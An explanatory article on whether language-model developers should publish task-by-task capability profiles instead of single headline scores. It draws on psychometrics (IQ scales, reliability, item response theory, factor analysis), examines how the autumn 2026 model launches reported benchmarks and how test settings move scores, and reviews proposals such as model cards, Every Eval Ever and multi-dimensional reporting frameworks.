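# Capability profiles for language models: the case for and against publishing task-by-task scores on a common scale

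## Headline scores, capability profiles and how test scores are expressed

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write software, summarise contracts, translate and solve equations, but it may do some of these far better than others. Yet developers and testing organisations tend to sum up a model in one number, such as an index value, a leaderboard rank or an "IQ". Some researchers want developers to publish a capability profile instead, which is a set of separate scores for different abilities or kinds of task, on a scale that lets readers compare them.

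Suppose two models take tests in four kinds of work: writing code, reviewing contracts, translating, and answering customers' emails. Model A scores 90, 30, 60 and 60. Model B scores 60 on all four. Both average 60, so a table of averages alone would show a tie. But a software firm should choose A, and a law firm should choose B, which gets twice as many contract tasks right.

The tie also depends on the weights. A and B differ only on code and contracts, so in any weighted average A's lead over B is 30 times the weight on code minus 30 times the weight on contracts. With equal weights, the lead is zero. If code counts double (weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2), A scores 66 to B's 60, and if contracts count double instead, A scores 54 while B stays at 60. Even for a firm that needs all four kinds of work equally, the two models may perform differently. If a job takes one success at each kind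 of task, and the successes are independent of one another, A completes about 10 jobs in 100 (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6) and B about 13 (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A headline score is one number that stands for a model's overall ability. A composite is a headline score calculated from several tests. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it as a score that "combines several scores according to a specified formula". A subscore covers one part of a test or one ability, and appears alongside the total or instead of it. Model A's 90 for code is a subscore, its 60 overall is a composite, and its four figures together are its profile.

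Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, acknowledges the problem, warning that highly specialised models may score low on it "despite being very capable within their domain". *How Do You Measure AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, compares the buyer's position to looking at a group of Olympic gold medallists without knowing which sport they play. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, say the problem arises because a benchmark average predicts performance in use only if conditions in use match those of the test. It is reasonable to assume such a match for a system with one job, but not for a model that people apply to nearly everything.

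A profile can still hide differences within a capability, since Model A's 90 for code is itself an average over many tasks. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of two models with similar coding scores that excel at different things, such as generating code and debugging it. The method in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) is much more detailed. It builds a profile for a particular application, reports each result with the conditions under which it was measured, and produces no general ranking.

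### Percentages, percentiles and the IQ scale

The simplest score is a raw percentage. A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86, but that figure depends on the questions as well as on the model. Blind guessing earns about 25 on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Model A's 30 for contracts could mean almost no skill if it came from such a test. It could also be a good result if most lawyers fail the test. So nobody can tell from the raw figures alone whether A is better at code than at contracts.

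A percentile rank is the percentage of scores in a group that fall below a given score, so a test-taker with a rank of 84 scored higher than 84 per cent of the group. This group, called the norm group, might be all adults in one country or all candidates for a profession.

IQ scores carry the same kind of information in other units. Testers first work out z, the test-taker's distance from the norm group's mean in standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. They then convert it:

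IQ = 100 + 15z

If adults average 50 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a score of 70 is two standard deviations above the mean, which gives a z-score of 2 and an IQ of 130. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, each z-score corresponds to a fixed percentile.

| z | IQ | Percentile rank | Share of norm group scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 85 | 16 | 84% |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
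| 1 | 115 | 84 | 16% |
| 2 | 130 | 98 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 145 | 99.9 | 0.13% |

An IQ of 130 therefore means a place in roughly the top 2 per cent of the norm group. It does not mean "30 per cent smarter than average", because the 100 and the 15 are both conventions. The formula 50 + 10z would serve just as well, and on that scale the same person would score 70, or "40 per cent smarter". Percentages make sense only on a scale where zero means none of the quantity, as with weight or price, and the IQ scale has no such zero.

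Converting an IQ to a percentile assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Publishers of IQ tests transform raw scores to fit that curve, but a benchmark's raw scores may be distributed very differently. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is doing AI benchmarking right*, point out that most of the population would cluster at the bottom on difficult or knowledge-heavy tasks, and suggest using narrower comparison groups for these, such as mathematics undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers. Their main complaint is that almost all benchmarks come with a single "human performance" figure or none. An average alone does not determine a model's percentile, which also depends on how widely human scores vary. If people average 50, a model scores 60, and human scores follow the bell curve, the model is at about the 69th percentile when the standard deviation is 20 and above the 99th when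 it is 4.

The choice of norm group matters as much as the spread. The score of 70 that gave an IQ of 130 among adults in general gives an IQ of 70 among mathematicians who average 80 with a standard deviation of 5. Norms can also turn a model's lowest raw score into its best result by human standards. If the people in the norm group average 85 on the coding test and 20 on the contracts test, with a standard deviation of 5 on each, Model A's 90 for code becomes 115 and its 30 for contracts becomes 130.

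### Ranking a test-taker and describing what it can do

Percentiles and IQs are norm-referenced, meaning they compare a test-taker with others. A criterion-referenced score shows how much of a defined set of tasks the test-taker can do. In a driving test, for example, the examiner checks whether the candidate can park, merge and stop, regardless of how many others can. Examiners often also need a cut score, which is the lowest passing score.

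The two kinds of score can give different impressions of the same model. A model might outrank 99 per cent of adults at spotting missing clauses in a lease and still miss half of them, which a law firm would want to know before relying on it. Norm-referenced scores also cannot distinguish between two models that both beat everybody in the norm group, whereas a harder set of tasks can.

A raw percentage is criterion-referenced if the questions fairly sample the work it is meant to describe. A score of 86 per cent on a 500-question test measures performance on those questions. Using it to draw conclusions about contract review requires evidence that the questions represent that work.

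### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences and not measurement error. A benchmark is reliable if a tester can run it twice on the same models and get nearly the same scores both times. In the National Academies' *Glossary*, from the US scientific advisory body, the definition for classical test theory is a ratio:

reliability = true-score variance / observed-score variance

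The variance of observed scores (the square of their standard deviation) is the true variance plus the variance that error adds. If real differences among models contribute 80 and error contributes 20, the reliability is 80/100, or 0.8. On the IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15, the typical error is then 15 × √(1 − 0.8), or nearly 7 points.

Reliability depends on both the test and the group of models taking it. On the same test, reliability falls to 0.2 for a set of closely matched models whose real differences contribute a variance of only 5, even though the test is no noisier. Subscores have a further problem because each is based on fewer tasks. A score of 60 per cent on 100 tasks has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points, while the same score on 25 tasks has an error of about 10.

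Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A "construct" is an ability that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives an example from mathematics. A tester can count correct answers to textbook questions on linear algebra, but has to infer "mathematical reasoning" from the counts.

A test can be reliable without being valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes an imaginary coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from one run to the next. Its questions come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-ranked models are the ones whose training data included that site, so the benchmark measures memory for particular solutions. Adding more questions from the same site would make the scores more precise but not more valid.

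By the Stanford AIMS Lab's definition, a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. The first condition matters especially for headline scores. Treating a composite as a measurement of "overall ability" assumes that there is one such ability, whereas treating it as a plain average, much like a price index, assumes little. In human testing, the argument over whether a single overall ability exists centers on the general factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation across many tests.

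Testers cannot tell from scores alone what causes them, so they gather indirect evidence. For example, two tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a test of common knowledge. Every entry in a profile needs this check. If code scores and contract scores rose and fell together across all models, the two columns would give the same information.

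### The item response curve

Percentages and ranks describe performance on a whole test. An item response model works on the single task, and gives the chance of success from the gap between a test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. The basic curve, as Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, sets it out, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P is the probability of a correct answer and exp is the exponential function. The task's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as ability passes the task's difficulty.

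Let a be 1. When ability equals difficulty, the gap is zero, exp(0) is 1, and P is 1/2, or 0.50. A task's difficulty is therefore the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, exp(−1) is 0.368 and P is 1/1.368, or 0.73.

Harris (1989) explains in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* that a probability of 0.47 means about 47 of 100 test-takers with the same ability would succeed at the task, or one of them would succeed at about 47 of 100 similar tasks. Individual results still vary. In Harris's sample data, a test-taker with an ability of −0.47 gets 7 of 14 questions right, while a slightly abler one, at −0.45, gets 5. Harris's formula multiplies *a* by 1.7 and Baker's does not, so anyone comparing published values of *a* has to find out which formula the publisher used. Harris and Baker also give a version with a minimum probability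 of success, to account for lucky guesses.

The curve puts test-takers and tasks on the same scale. An ability estimate is therefore criterion-referenced, meaning that it gives the chance of success at any task of known difficulty. The scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for IQ. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of the probabilities.

The basic curve also assumes that one ability lies behind all the answers, which Harris calls "an assumption seldom, if ever, met in realistic testing situations". Models A and B violate it. As long as a is positive, the test-taker with the higher ability has the better chance at every task, but A beats B at code and loses to B at contracts. No single ability value for each model can produce both results. The curve can still describe both models if each kind of work has its own ability scale.

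### Three meanings of "IQ-style"

People who ask for "IQ-style" scores for AI may want quite different things. Some want a single number. The AI IQ website, described in VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, gives each model an estimated IQ and plots it against the cost of using the model. A single score can hide the difference between A and B, just as their average does, whatever units it uses.

"IQ-style" can also mean a human-referenced scale, whose units come from how people perform. Such a scale can apply to one kind of task. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026) builds one for mathematics by estimating how rare an achievement is and converting that rarity to an IQ using the bell curve. About 7,000 American students a year qualify for the AIME, a selective contest, out of a birth cohort of about 4.1 million, so a qualifier is roughly 1 in 600 and gets a "Math-IQ" of 144. This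 calculation treats everyone who never entered as unable to qualify, so it probably overstates how rare the skill is. Using a human-referenced scale does not require giving a model an IQ test. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault want full human distributions for benchmarks but call IQ tests "farcical" for language models, because the tests rely heavily on knowledge and processing speed.

A capability profile can also be a battery, a set of subtests with separate scores. Modern IQ tests usually report scores for several narrower abilities alongside the overall score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) applies this approach to AI. It uses ten abilities, including general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and bases them on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It also gives each ability a weight of 10 per cent, so the weighted scores can be added into a composite score.

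The proposals for capability profiles use the human-referenced scale and the test battery, but not the single overall score. Model A would have four scores, each relative to a named group of people, instead of an overall score of 60.

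## What developers publish now and what has been proposed instead

Large developers describe a new model in a launch announcement, which includes selected benchmark results, and in a system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that a system card is a technical report on how a developer built, evaluated and deployed a system.

Much of a typical system card is about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, with tests for risk levels that OpenAI calls High and Critical. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers similar topics. Anthropic also includes tests of ordinary capabilities in its cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs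 a simulated vending business. A buyer who wants to know how well a model handles contracts or translation will mostly have to rely on announcements.

### The autumn 2026 launches

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that pass a verification programme. The announcement included a table of fourteen benchmarks, which also listed scores for Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), one of the new Claude models led on 13 of the 15 lines of scores.

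Several of those lines are for coding. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, Fable scored 49.1 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 and Carbon 41.1. Fable's largest gains over its previous version were outside coding. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) highlights the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs, where the score rose from 17.9 to 41.3 per cent, and simulated robotics, where it rose from 27.6 to 64.9.

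OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and emphasised a different set of tests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists Agents' Last Exam (professional work in many steps), Terminal-Bench-Science, the Vals Science Index, LifeVal and a test of legal assignments. It gives several results as differences between scores. For example, Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5 per cent of the cost. A buyer would care whether that lead meant 15.5 against 10 or 95.5 against 90.

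Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as the company's strongest model and highlighted cybersecurity and long tasks.

The Anthropic and OpenAI launches therefore have few benchmarks in common. Both include FrontierCode 2.0. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is in Anthropic's table, where Carbon beats Fable by 53.9 per cent to 51.4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its previous flagship, also included AutomationBench. Anthropic cited the Remote Labor Index, and OpenAI cited LifeVal and the Vals Science Index. Even in Anthropic's own table, Vonk counts seven rows with a dash in place of a score for GPT-6 Astra or Carbon.

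Readers who want to compare all three developers' models on the same tests have to go to an outside tester. Artificial Analysis publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index, along with results for the nine evaluations that go into it. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first overall, with 59 points, and first on four of the nine evaluations, but behind other models in coding and office-type knowledge work. These separate results are closer to a capability profile than anything in the developers' launches.

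Anthropic gives advice by kind of task, but in words rather than scores. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company recommends Opus 5.5 for most work, smaller models for simple jobs such as classification, and Fable 5.2 for the hardest projects in coding, finance and the sciences. Mowshowitz still edits with Opus 5.5, having found it "actively better there". A customer who edits for a living would want to see editing scores for both models.

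### How test settings move a score

A model's score depends on the test settings the tester chose: the prompt, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts and surrounding software. Reasoning effort controls how much text the model generates while working towards an answer. More effort usually costs more and often improves the score.

Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode 2.0, for example, varied with the setting. Vonk reports that it scored 45.3 per cent at High and 49.1 per cent at the next setting, Xhigh. Franzen found in the system card that it scored lower at Max, the most expensive setting, than at Xhigh, although the average task cost $44.70 at Max, against $6.72 at High.

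The effort setting can also change which model scores higher. Opus 5.5's best score on the same test was 45.5, at $12.82 a task. Fable scored 3.6 points higher than that at Xhigh and 0.2 points lower at High. Anthropic's table compared Fable at Xhigh with Carbon at Medium, so some of the eight-point gap between them may come from effort, and readers can't tell from the table how much.

Tools have a similar effect. R&D World (2026) collected developers' figures on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, for the models current in June 2026.

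| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |

Tools don't raise every model's score by the same amount, so readers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed number. With tools, GPT-5.5 gained almost twice as much as Mythos 5, and Mythos 5's 2.2-point lead over Mythos Preview disappeared. Running several copies of a model can also raise its score. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 working alone and 93.3 as a team of agents.

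The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each task, and that its attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report about 40 per cent, while one who allows five and counts a task as solved if any of them works will report about 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵). Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the first is the relevant one for a customer who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

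The software surrounding a model, often called a harness or scaffold, feeds it tasks, lets it use tools and collects its answers. In its comparison of coding agents, Artificial Analysis ran Carbon in Google's Antigravity and Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Carbon scored 59 and Opus 5.5 scored 62. This is a fair comparison of two products a programmer might use, but it is less clear as a comparison of the models, since either might do better or worse in the other's software.

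Even on multiple-choice tests, scores depend on the harness. Some harnesses take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, while others let the model write an answer and then search the text for it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can score differently under the two methods. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* recounts how staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, found conflicting scores for one LLaMA model on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and after a long investigation traced the conflict to different harnesses. According to IBM Research, scores from nominally identical evaluations quite often differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

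Safeguards are a newer complication, because Fable may hand a request on a sensitive subject to another model, called a fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected outside testing of the June version. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to the older Opus 4.8 on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and included the older model's answers in the score. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of results, one with the fallback answers and one that penalised refusals. Fable 5.2's results on the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

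Suppose 8 tasks out of 100 go to the fallback, which solves 4 of them, and the main model solves 69 of the other 92. The score is 73 if the tester counts both models' answers, 69 if every fallback counts as a failure, and 75 if the tester drops those 8 tasks. That six-point spread is larger than many leads developers announce. The first score is probably the most useful to an ordinary customer, who gets the fallback's answers too, but it doesn't describe a single model.

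Developers can misreport their own test settings. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on Vending-Bench from "max" to "high".

### Why a long table is not yet a profile

A capability profile on a common scale needs the same kinds of task for every model, known settings, and units that mean the same thing in every column. Anthropic's fourteen benchmarks are much more informative than one number, but they do not meet these conditions.

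The most obvious problem is that the table reports scores in different units and gives no way to convert between them. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent in simulated robotics and 49.1 on FrontierCode 2.0. As with Model A's raw scores for code and contracts, these percentages do not show which kind of work the model does better. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, adds a third unit. One of its two scores is an Elo rating, a measure used in chess and calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. Opus 5.5 has 1,800 points and Fable has 1,785. Under the standard Elo formula, Opus would win about 52 comparisons in 100, so the two are nearly level. Fable leads on the other score, which measures how often the work meets written requirements.

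Labels are also unreliable. Anthropic found Fable 5.2 ahead of other leading models on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported scores on its own robotics test of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 78 for Sol and 75 for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 was not out when Anthropic published, so the results do not conflict. But a buyer reading a column headed "robotics" would need to know which test the scores came from before choosing a model.

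Vonk points out that the cybersecurity and biology scores under Fable's name belong to Mythos 5.2, which most customers cannot use. Vonk also writes that all fourteen rows are Anthropic's own measurements, but Anthropic seems not to have measured every rival's score itself. Franzen reports a warning in the system card that labs had used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, so the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is only approximate. Developers also choose which tests to show, which can make a model look better.

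Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and the author of a new book on benchmarks, takes a harsher view of the whole practice. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the magazine's summary, he believes they are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", and has studied both where they went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway. The interview's introduction gives the example of ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. A neural network's win on it in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning, the method behind today's models. If Hardt is right, a bad test can still point researchers in a useful direction, but a buyer can't tell from the field's progress which model to trust with a lease.

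### Proposals for fuller reporting

Some proposals leave scores in their original units and ask for more information about them. The model card is the oldest of these still in use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with every trained model, stating its intended uses, the data used to test it, and its results broken down by relevant conditions, such as demographic groups. One of the paper's examples was a system that detects smiles in photographs. The list of relevant conditions is manageable for a system with a single job, but not for a general-purpose language model, which may be one reason why a language model's card can run to hundreds of pages without containing the figure that a particular customer wants.

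In *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI*, published in Science, Burnell and colleagues (2023) asked people who report results to break performance down by features of the tasks and to release the result for each test question. The second request is more powerful because it lets readers calculate scores the developer may not have thought of. With Model A's result on every contract question, a law firm could pick out the questions about leases and calculate its own subscore. But if the questions are released along with the answers, they can end up in the training data of later models.

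Both papers are appeals to developers and other evaluators, who do the measuring and can ignore the advice. Every Eval Ever (its makers write EveryEvalEver) is a tool that anyone can use without a developer's permission. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere lead the project, which consists of a standard file format for evaluation results and a public database of them. Each record has four blocks:

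- who produced the result, and how
- which model the tester used, and whether it ran on the tester's own machines or through a company's service
- the generation settings, such as temperature, which controls the randomness of the output
- how to interpret the score

Contributors can add the model's answer to each prompt, which is close to what Burnell and colleagues wanted. Software converts results from three widely used harnesses and several leaderboards into the format. No one can overwrite a record unnoticed, and when two results for the same model conflict, the database keeps both so that users can check the settings for the reason.

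IBM Research says the collection holds about 230,000 results, which already show how little evaluators usually disclose. Model providers named the platform that served their model in only 2 per cent of cases, and gave important settings such as temperature in less than a quarter. The project cannot force them to disclose more. Contributors may leave fields blank, which keeps useful results in the database and still lets users see that something is missing. Coverage is strongest for single models working with text and only partial for teams of agents, where much of the current competition lies.

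Every Eval Ever can show whether two results for the same test came from the same conditions, which any sensible common scale would need first. It does not create such a scale, so a 64.9 and a 49.1 from different tests remain as hard to compare in the database as they were in Anthropic's table.

### Proposals for profiles in shared units

Other proposals would change the units in which scores are reported. The ADeLe Team wants other evaluators to adopt its scales, which rate how much each task demands of each of several abilities. A model's profile can then show the level of demand it can handle for each ability. Testers could produce such a profile for any model whose answers to rated tasks they can obtain. Because the scales aren't tied to any one benchmark, a buyer could compare results from different tests.

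In September 2026, Raza and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Toronto proposed a framework that profiles models on eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Evaluators score a model on each benchmark in that benchmark's own units, then convert the result to a band from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"), using one of six kinds of conversion rule depending on the metric.

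Every score also has a bootstrap confidence interval. To calculate it, a tester repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. The interval is commonly the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated scores. For a model that solves 60 of 100 tasks, it would run from about 50 to 70. If the line between "adequate" and "good" were at 65, the reader would see that the model might belong in either band.

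Evaluators mark a dimension "N/A" if no suitable test exists for that kind of system, so that a missing test does not look like a zero. Some results override the ordinary bands. If an agent takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20 per cent or more, its safety band is 0, however well it did on other safety tests. Evaluators void a benchmark altogether if its measure of contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data) is 0.40 or more.

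The framework has no default composite score. Evaluators may calculate a weighted total for a specific decision, but they have to declare and justify the weights before scoring. This would stop a vendor from trying several sets of weights and keeping the one that ranks its model first.

However, the design is coarse as a capability profile. Capability is only one of its eight dimensions, so Model A's 90 for code and 30 for contracts would both fall under it, and a reader would have to go back to the original scores to see the difference. The suggested tests may not separate the best models either. The main test of mathematical reasoning is GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and leading models would all get a 4 on it. OpenAI reports 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra even on the research-level problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Raza and colleagues call testing the framework in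 real deployments an essential next step. For now, it is a set of instructions that developers and outside evaluators could follow, mostly using existing benchmarks.

Nobody can run every test on every model, so in the October 2026 design in *Toward Collective Model Intelligence*, the company SinapisAI measures a model on some tasks, predicts its scores on the rest from earlier results, and stores the two kinds of score separately. Each profile also records which tasks it covers, where the evidence came from and, when available, how uncertain it is. Scores are normalised within a domain, which can be a benchmark or a defined group of similar tasks.

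If SinapisAI had profiled Model A, its 90 for code might be a measurement and its 30 for contracts a prediction. A law firm that saw only the two numbers might reject the model without realizing that it had never been tested on contracts. If the 30 were marked as a prediction, the firm could check it by running the model on fifty of its own contracts. SinapisAI built the profiles for its own software, which picks a model for each incoming request, so developers only have to make a model available. But keeping measured and predicted scores in separate columns would be just as useful in a public report.

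*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that evaluators should test generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a model performs across many tasks, instead of "intelligence". It argues that intelligence has no stable definition, and that scores on tests of it, such as abstract visual puzzles, fail to predict performance in practical work such as summarising or coding. The paper does not propose a reporting format or scale.

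A profile suits that aim because breadth is visible only when tasks are scored separately. But a buyer does not always need generality. A software firm, for example, should still choose Model A over Model B, though B's scores are more even.

### Cost, control and obsolescence

All of these proposals would take money and time. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the results in the Every Eval Ever database would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost the most. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes for each task in its index. At that price, a profile covering ten abilities, with 100 tasks per ability and five runs per task, would cost about $133,000 for one model at one setting.

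One proposal is to share evaluation results. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face who works on Every Eval Ever, argues that people would not need to run expensive evaluations "again and again" if they could find and trust existing results. There is some evidence that existing results can be trusted. When the project's researchers re-ran models on tasks from HELM, an established leaderboard, their results mostly matched the official ones, and they could identify the procedural faults that caused the mismatches.

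The other reply is to test less, either by keeping only the most informative questions or by predicting scores as SinapisAI does. Predictions work when a new model resembles earlier ones. They are most likely to fail for a model with an unusual strength or weakness, which is also the model whose profile a buyer would most want. A simpler way to save money is to test at cheaper settings. Fable's FrontierCode result at High cost less than a sixth as much as the one at Max, and most customers will not run at Max anyway.

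Who should run the tests is harder to settle. Developers have the model first and know how to get the best from it, but, in Vonk's phrase, "the vendor holds the ruler". Outside testers have less to gain from a high score but often have less access. Mythos 5 was never publicly released, so outsiders could not evaluate it independently. Fable 5's fallbacks complicated outside testers' results. Early access helps, and Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 before its launch. Simula's researchers instead compared Anthropic's cards with OpenAI's and Google's for transparency and for how far outsiders could verify them. This requires no access to the model, but it cannot show whether a score is right.

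Smaller developers may gain the most from a shared format. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems in the Every Eval Ever database. Jan Batzner, who co-leads the project, expects fuller records to benefit small providers in particular.

Results also go out of date quickly. Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October, but by 17 November both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had passed it. Fable 5.2 came out two months after Fable 5.1. Tests can run out of room to measure improvement too. GPT-6 Astra's launch results included 98 per cent on FrontierMath's top tier, 99.9 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench.

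SinapisAI's design handles new models by tying each profile to one version. A revised model needs fresh tests, and the old profile continues to describe the old model, which some customers will still be running. The best solution for tests that have become too easy is a scale that places tasks and models in the same units, as item response models and ADeLe's demand levels do. Evaluators can then add harder tasks without changing the meaning of earlier scores, provided that some models take both the old tasks and the new ones. Percentages stop at 100, so evaluators who rely on them have to replace the test and restart the record of progress from a lower number.

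## What human testing learned about reporting separate scores

Proposals for capability profiles assume that separate scores contain information that the total leaves out. Psychologists have been testing that assumption on people for more than a century. The dispute over it began with Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), which reported that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike.

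In one experiment, Spearman measured how finely children could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and had three people grade the children's intelligence. This gave nine correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. If sharp senses had nothing to do with intelligence, about half the correlations should have been negative, but all were positive. The smallest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38.

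Errors of measurement make two abilities look less closely related than they are, so Spearman worked out a correction:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Spearman had repeat gradings for only one of the measures and assumed that the others were about as noisy. On that assumption, correcting for noise raised the average correlation from 0.38 to 0.60. A second method gave 0.54, which Spearman adopted. Spearman explained correlations like these by proposing that a general ability contributes to every test, while each test also draws on something specific to it. Psychologists call the shared part the general factor, or g.

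### Factor analysis with four tests

Factor analysis is a method for finding out how few underlying dimensions can account for a table of correlations. Suppose that a large group of people take four tests, with these results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
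| Mental rotation | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor accounts for the whole table, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Vocabulary's squared loading is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. Dividing vocabulary's three correlations by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for mental rotation. The two remaining correlations provide a check. Arithmetic and rotation should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and puzzles and rotation at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and both match the table. Real data never fit this neatly, so software finds the loadings that fit best.

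A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. Here it is 81 per cent for vocabulary but only 36 per cent for mental rotation. So even when one factor explains every correlation perfectly, most of the variation in a particular test can come from a specific skill or from error.

Now suppose that puzzles and rotation correlate at 0.70 instead of 0.42. Vocabulary's loading is still 0.9 if we calculate it from arithmetic and puzzles, but it is 0.7 if we calculate it from puzzles and rotation. A single factor no longer fits the correlations, because the two spatial tests have something in common that the others lack.

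Thurstone gave 240 students more than fifty tests and, in *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), reported many clusters of related tests. He argued for several separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory, and thought a profile of them described a person better than a total score did.

The correlations could not settle the matter, because at least two solutions reproduce all six correlations in the altered table exactly. In the first, which is closer to Spearman's view, the general factor keeps its old loadings and the two spatial tests also share a smaller factor. The second replaces the general factor with a verbal-numerical ability and a spatial ability that correlate at 0.77.

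### The layered model and the Wechsler tests

The second solution suggests a way to reconcile the two views. If separate abilities correlate, an analyst can run a factor analysis on the abilities themselves and find a general factor one level up. John Carroll did this in a 1993 book that reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data. His model has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, about eight broad ones in the middle and a general factor at the top. Psychologists later merged it with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had distinguished fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems) from crystallised ability (using what one has learned). The result is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, from which *A Definition of AGI* took its ten abilities.

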